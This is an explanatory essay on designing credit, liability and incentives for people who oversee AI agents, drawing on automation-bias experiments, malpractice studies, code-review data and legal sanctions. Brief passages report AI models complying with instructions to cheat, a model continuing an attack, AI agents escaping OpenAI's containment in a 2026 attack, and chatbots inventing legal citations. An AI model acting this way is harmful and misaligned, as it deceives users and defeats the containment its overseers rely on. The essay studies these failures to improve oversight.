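The rarer the AI's errors, the more a firm has to pay to get a reviewer to look for them. Suppose that a reviewer who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches that fraction of the errors, and that the effort costs the reviewer $50 × e². If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the firm would have to pay the reviewer $2,500 for each correct result to get half of the errors caught. If the AI is wrong 0.2% of the time, the firm would have to pay $25,000.

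The penalty needed to motivate a reviewer to check carefully grows as errors become rarer, but a reviewer with $200,000 can't pay more than that. Personal liability therefore becomes a weaker incentive as AI agents become more reliable, even though each remaining error may do just as much harm.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in some of the AI's output and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. In the same example, the firm could plant errors in 5% of tasks and pay $1,000 for each correction. The reviewer would again catch half of the errors, however accurate the AI was, at an average cost of $25 per task. The method works because planted errors provide evidence of reviewers' effort more often than real errors, which are rare. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The maintenance firm could plant an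 error by occasionally adding a supplier's server to a list of test machines.

However, an engineer could catch every planted server by rejecting every plan. The firm also needs her to approve good plans, and whether she does depends on what she gains from approving them.

### Four ways to give credit and liability

Suppose that the repair is worth $50,000, and that the firm gets this benefit even if an intrusion happens during testing. The engineer receives a share k of the benefit as credit, in the form of pay, promotion or reputation, and bears a share s of any harm. If she thinks that the risk of an intrusion is r, approving the plan is in her interest when

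k × $50,000 > s × r × $1,000,000

If k and s are equal, they cancel out, and she approves exactly those plans whose benefit is greater than their expected harm, which here means plans with a risk below 5%. The table shows her average gain or loss from approving a fairly safe plan and a dangerous one when each share is either 0% or 100%.

| Who gets the credit | Who bears the liability | Plan with a 0.5% risk | Plan with a 10% risk |
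|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Engineer | Gains $45,000, approves | Loses $50,000, refuses |
| AI agent | Engineer | Loses $5,000, refuses | Loses $100,000, refuses |
| Engineer | AI agent | Gains $50,000, approves | Gains $50,000, approves |
| AI agent | AI agent | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

Only the engineer with both credit and liability makes the right decision about both plans. Equal shares of credit and liability aren't enough for good oversight, though, if the shares are too small. With a tenth of each, she would still want to approve the right plans, but reviewing the plans would save her only $1,500, so she wouldn't review them to find out which were right.

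If she bears liability but gets no credit, she refuses useful work. She doesn't need to read the plan, because refusing is free and approving can only hurt her. The care model predicted that full liability would make her review the plan, but it assumed the repair would go ahead. If she can stop the repair, she needs a reason to let it proceed. Reviewing the plan costs her $9,000, and approving it after review still leaves her with $5,000 of expected liability, so she would need at least 28% of the benefit to prefer this to refusing.

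The separation view may give the model the credit while humans keep the liability, which is a real danger. It is less serious for the firm, which gets a working repair whoever is named as its author, than for individuals, such as a mathematician who vouches for a proof that a model found. If the model gets all the credit and the mathematician would get all the blame for an error, the mathematician's sensible choice is not to vouch for the proof.

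With credit but no liability, the engineer would approve even the dangerous plan, whose expected harm is twice its benefit. Air Canada would have been in this position if the tribunal had accepted its apparent argument about the chatbot, since it would have kept the savings from automation while its customers paid for the mistakes. Partial liability reduces the problem but does not remove it. With full credit and half the liability, the engineer would approve plans with a risk of up to 10%, twice what she should accept.

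If the AI agent gets both the credit and the liability, as the third view might suggest, the engineer has no reason to review the plan or care what happens to it. This arrangement could work only if the agent responded to rewards and penalties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that it might be harder to ensure that agents act as people intend if they pursue their own financial interests.

Credit can also give people a reason to think, but only if it depends on their being right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who can accept an AI's answer or make the effort to work out their own. Their incentive to make the effort depends on the reward for a correct answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the person would be right 95% of the time, and the effort costs $100. If the reward and penalty add up to $1,000, the person accepts the AI's answer,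 because the extra accuracy is worth only $50. If they add up to $4,000, the extra accuracy is worth $200, so the person does the work. The engineer with credit but no liability has no such reason, because she gets the credit for the repair even if the plan leads to an intrusion.

The firm could therefore reward the engineer for good decisions, including justified refusals, and still credit the agent with finding the repair. Mistaken refusals are hard to detect, though. If she approves a dangerous plan, the supplier will complain, but if she refuses a safe one, nobody finds out that it would have worked. The firm could run a sample of refused plans on an isolated copy of its systems to see which were safe.

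## What studies show about overseers who are held accountable

The care model predicts that the engineer will read a plan more closely if she stands to lose more by missing something in it. Psychologists began testing ideas like this in the 1990s, with people in simulated cockpits with partly automated instruments.

### Students, pilots and automated aids

In an experiment Skitka reports in *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to follow a target on a screen while they watched a map and some gauges for events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though Skitka had told them that the gauges were always accurate and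 the aid wasn't.

Psychologists call this excessive reliance on a machine "automation bias." Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An AI agent could similarly improve the maintenance firm's work overall while making its engineers worse at noticing the agent's mistakes.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, either overall or in one respect. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who didn't expect to justify anything. Expecting to justify their response times or how well they followed the target didn't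 have this effect. So if the firm only ever asks the engineer why repairs are late, she will probably become faster but not more careful.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues got a different result with airline pilots. Telling the pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they *felt* accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The experimenters' instructions may have added little because professional pilots already answer for their flying every day.

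*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to identify targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviewed the research on accountability and automation and found only the combat experiment and the 2000 experiment. In both, a researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, including their scores. But people who think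 nobody is recording anything may behave differently for reasons other than accountability.

These experiments were too short to show whether the effect wears off. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 people, though it did not involve AI. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the rest. Those held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for how well they reasoned, and the gap grew over time.

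This doesn't necessarily favour judging the engineer by outcomes. Forecasters regularly learn whether they were right, but she would rarely learn that she had missed a dangerous plan. Accountability for reasoning also had an advantage in the tournament, where it led people to share what they knew more effectively.

### Checking what an AI suggests

Automation bias also affects people who use newer AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, as the care model would predict. People who liked AI also corrected fewer. According to the report, the strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

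*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all gave experts tasks that resembled their real work. The survey suggests that people may defer to AI when they have no incentive to review its advice. This is plausible, but the experts also knew more, so these studies can't show whether knowledge or incentives made the difference.

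Feeling responsible doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a system chose from one, two, four or six actions that it offered. Those who saw only one action felt less responsible than the others but made more accurate decisions, presumably because the system had already removed most of the bad options. They could reject the action but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of good recommendations than of whether people would notice a bad one.

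*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* describes a more direct test, in which people predict demand for a product, some with an AI tool. The researchers separately vary how much people trust the tool and how accountable they are for its errors. The experiment is under way and due to end in December 2027.

### Measuring the human's part

Accountability can improve an outcome only if the overseer has some influence over it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, which is written H. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that never varies has an entropy of zero. If Z is the outcome and M is everything the machine contributes, the human's causal responsibility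 is

H(Z | M) / H(Z)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone looks at what the machine did. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which the human's input settles. The ratio is 0 if the machine's contribution always determines the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about the outcome.

Suppose a program recommends approving half of all plans and refusing the rest, and the engineer makes the final decision. She overrules its approvals as often as its refusals. If she does so 10% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

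−0.1 × log₂(0.1) − 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

The total uncertainty is one bit, because she approves half of the plans overall, so her causal responsibility is 47%. It shrinks if the program improves and she has less reason to overrule it:

| How often she overrules the program | Her causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% |

The measure describes how much an engineer influences decisions, not how carefully she reviews them. An engineer who ignored the program and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who read every plan and always agreed with the program would score zero, even if she would have stopped a dangerous plan. A low score is therefore a reason to ask whether her review is worthwhile, but it doesn't prove that she neglected it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the method, calls it an initial step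 toward measuring responsibility in real systems.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that when a system is far better than its users, they may correctly feel that they contribute little but still interfere too often and make the results worse. Managers and other observers may overestimate the user's contribution and blame someone who was right to trust the system.

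*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases in which an automated system fails and the blame wrongly falls on a human who had little control over it. The human protects the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had told a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators thought it was closed, and early accounts blamed them for the accident.

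Elish's argument is based on case studies, so it doesn't show how common crumple zones are. But besides being unfair to the operator, such blame may reduce the pressure on the company that designed the panel.

### Radiologists and the juries that judge them

Liability can also encourage people to agree with an AI instead of checking it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people. Participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan, and found the radiologist more culpable if an AI had detected it. According to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, they were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had missed it too. They also found the radiologist less liable when they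 were told how often the AI was wrong.

Some of this is reasonable, because a radiologist who ignores a correct warning had a better chance to avoid the mistake. But jurors know how the case ended, while the radiologist had to decide whether the warning was a false alarm. If disagreeing with the AI is legally risky and agreeing with it is fairly safe, an unsure radiologist has a reason to agree. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

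An experiment with six radiologists, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, suggests that such worries could affect diagnoses. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times, and the researchers made some of the AI's results wrong. When the AI wrongly reported that nothing was there, the radiologists missed between 20.7% and 33.0% of abnormalities, compared with 2.7% when they had no AI. When it wrongly reported an abnormality, they raised a false alarm in 86.0% of cases if they believed the AI's result would stay on file, and in 80.5% if they believed it wouldn't. Both the experiment and this difference were small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if people defer more to an AI when a record could later show that they disagreed with it.

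Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German doctors, to judge a malpractice case. A patient with ovarian cancer comes to harm after chemotherapy. Depending on the version, the hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Americans rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

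| AI's recommendation | Doctor followed it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Americans considered a doctor who gave an unusual dose more reasonable if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had recommended the standard dose (5.16 to 4.74), so the AI's agreement seems to have offered some protection. Among the Germans, doctors made a similar distinction but others didn't. People did not always favour obedience, since they found rejecting advice to give an unusual dose about as acceptable as following it.

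Jurors can also be more lenient toward radiologists who visibly take more care. In a follow-up by Bernstein's team with nearly 300 mock jurors, the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly cleared it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it twice. This gives radiologists a reason to read scans twice, but it doesn't ensure that the second reading is careful. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

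If the maintenance firm used a second AI to check plans, its engineer could face the same incentive. She would have a good legal reason to follow the second AI's verdict, because approving a plan it had flagged would be hard to defend in court. She would also have much less reason to look for dangers it had missed, since approving a plan it had passed would look reasonable.

### Giving a machine a goal but not a method

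The studies so far concern people who check a machine's work, while *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what people ask machines to do. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

In the first experiment, with 597 people, about 95% of those who reported die rolls themselves were honest. When people had to specify which number a machine should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose example data to train the machine, about half chose honest data. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

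Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's moral discomfort with lying. A person who turns a dial toward profit can leave the lying to the machine without thinking of themselves as having asked for it. The machine's part in choosing the method gives people an excuse they seem willing to use, but it doesn't create a real gap in responsibility, because the causal contribution of the person who sets the dial is still easy to identify.

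Machines also refused less often than people. When instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Across this task and a similar one about taxes, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, although they would have earned more by obeying. A general reminder about honesty had some effect on the models, but an explicit ban on misreporting worked best. Similarly, Mythos 5 mostly stopped its attack when told to, but not when told about the victim. The four models in the die-roll task are old, so their rates may not apply to current ones.

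Participants in these experiments faced no penalty for cheating, so the results don't show how liability would have changed their behaviour. But they strengthen the objection to Yao's comparison with contractors, since people seem willing to use the vague instructions that a rule based on that comparison would reward.

### Code review when output doubles

Experiments usually give people enough time to check AI's work, but in the workplace AI can also increase the amount that needs checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are code changes added to the product after colleagues have had a chance to review them.

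By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The share of pull requests that were later undone stayed flat. But the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that humans were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, and that coverage fell because output grew even faster. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month. Those written with AI were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments.

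The flat rate of reverts is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary, because a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The company had also set a target for output but not for review, and output is what increased. This fits the result of the 2000 experiment, but the company didn't vary what it held people accountable for, so the effect of a target for careful review is unknown.

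A similar pattern appears in public code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large collection from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, got no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor had submitted, so it may reflect a few busy people more than AI-written code in general. The review rate was below 30% for people running fleets of agents. However, only about half of this group's pull requests had received a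 review in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI explains at most part of their low rate.

### Lawyers who sign what a chatbot wrote

Lawyers are a harder test of accountability because they already answer for every document they sign. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind the document. Checking that a case exists takes a few minutes, but in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated.

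The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it contained more than 700 decisions from around the world, most from that year. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded from the number of such cases that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. She removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar, although only one had used ChatGPT.

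The judge was right that accountability had not been enough to make these lawyers check, but the count can't show that accountability has no effect. Many more lawyers were using chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, and courts had learned to look for invented cases. If AI-assisted filings grew tenfold while decisions about invented cases grew fivefold, the rate per filing would have halved. Many entries in the database also involve people who represented themselves and so had no law licence to lose.

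The fines may have been too small. Suppose checking every citation in a brief costs $600 of a lawyer's time. If a $5,000 fine were the only penalty, the check would be worthwhile only if skipping it carried at least a 12% chance of being fined. Losing a client or a licence would cost far more, so the Alabama judge's sanctions should deter more lawyers than the fines did, provided lawyers believe they might get caught. To test this, researchers could compare the share of filings with invented cases before and after a court raised its penalties, using similar courts that hadn't raised theirs as a control.

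### OpenAI before and after the attack

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and its oversight of agents after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, starting before California sued in November. The lawsuit came too late to cause the first of these changes, but the expectation of a lawsuit could have caused them. Liability works mainly by making people consider what might happen to them, and state officials were already demanding information by early August.

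But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its staff learned from the attack that their containment didn't work, and customers and the public were alarmed. These pressures all arrived within weeks of one another, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed. If other developers with little to fear from a lawsuit made similar changes at about the same time, that would suggest they were learning from the attack rather than responding to liability.

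The months before July are more informative. The laws California is suing under already applied to OpenAI, AB 316 stopped it from blaming its agents' autonomy, and it was rich enough to pay for a great deal of harm. Yet it missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The company may have thought a serious incident unlikely, or doubted that a court would find it liable for one. Either belief would have weakened its incentive to take care.
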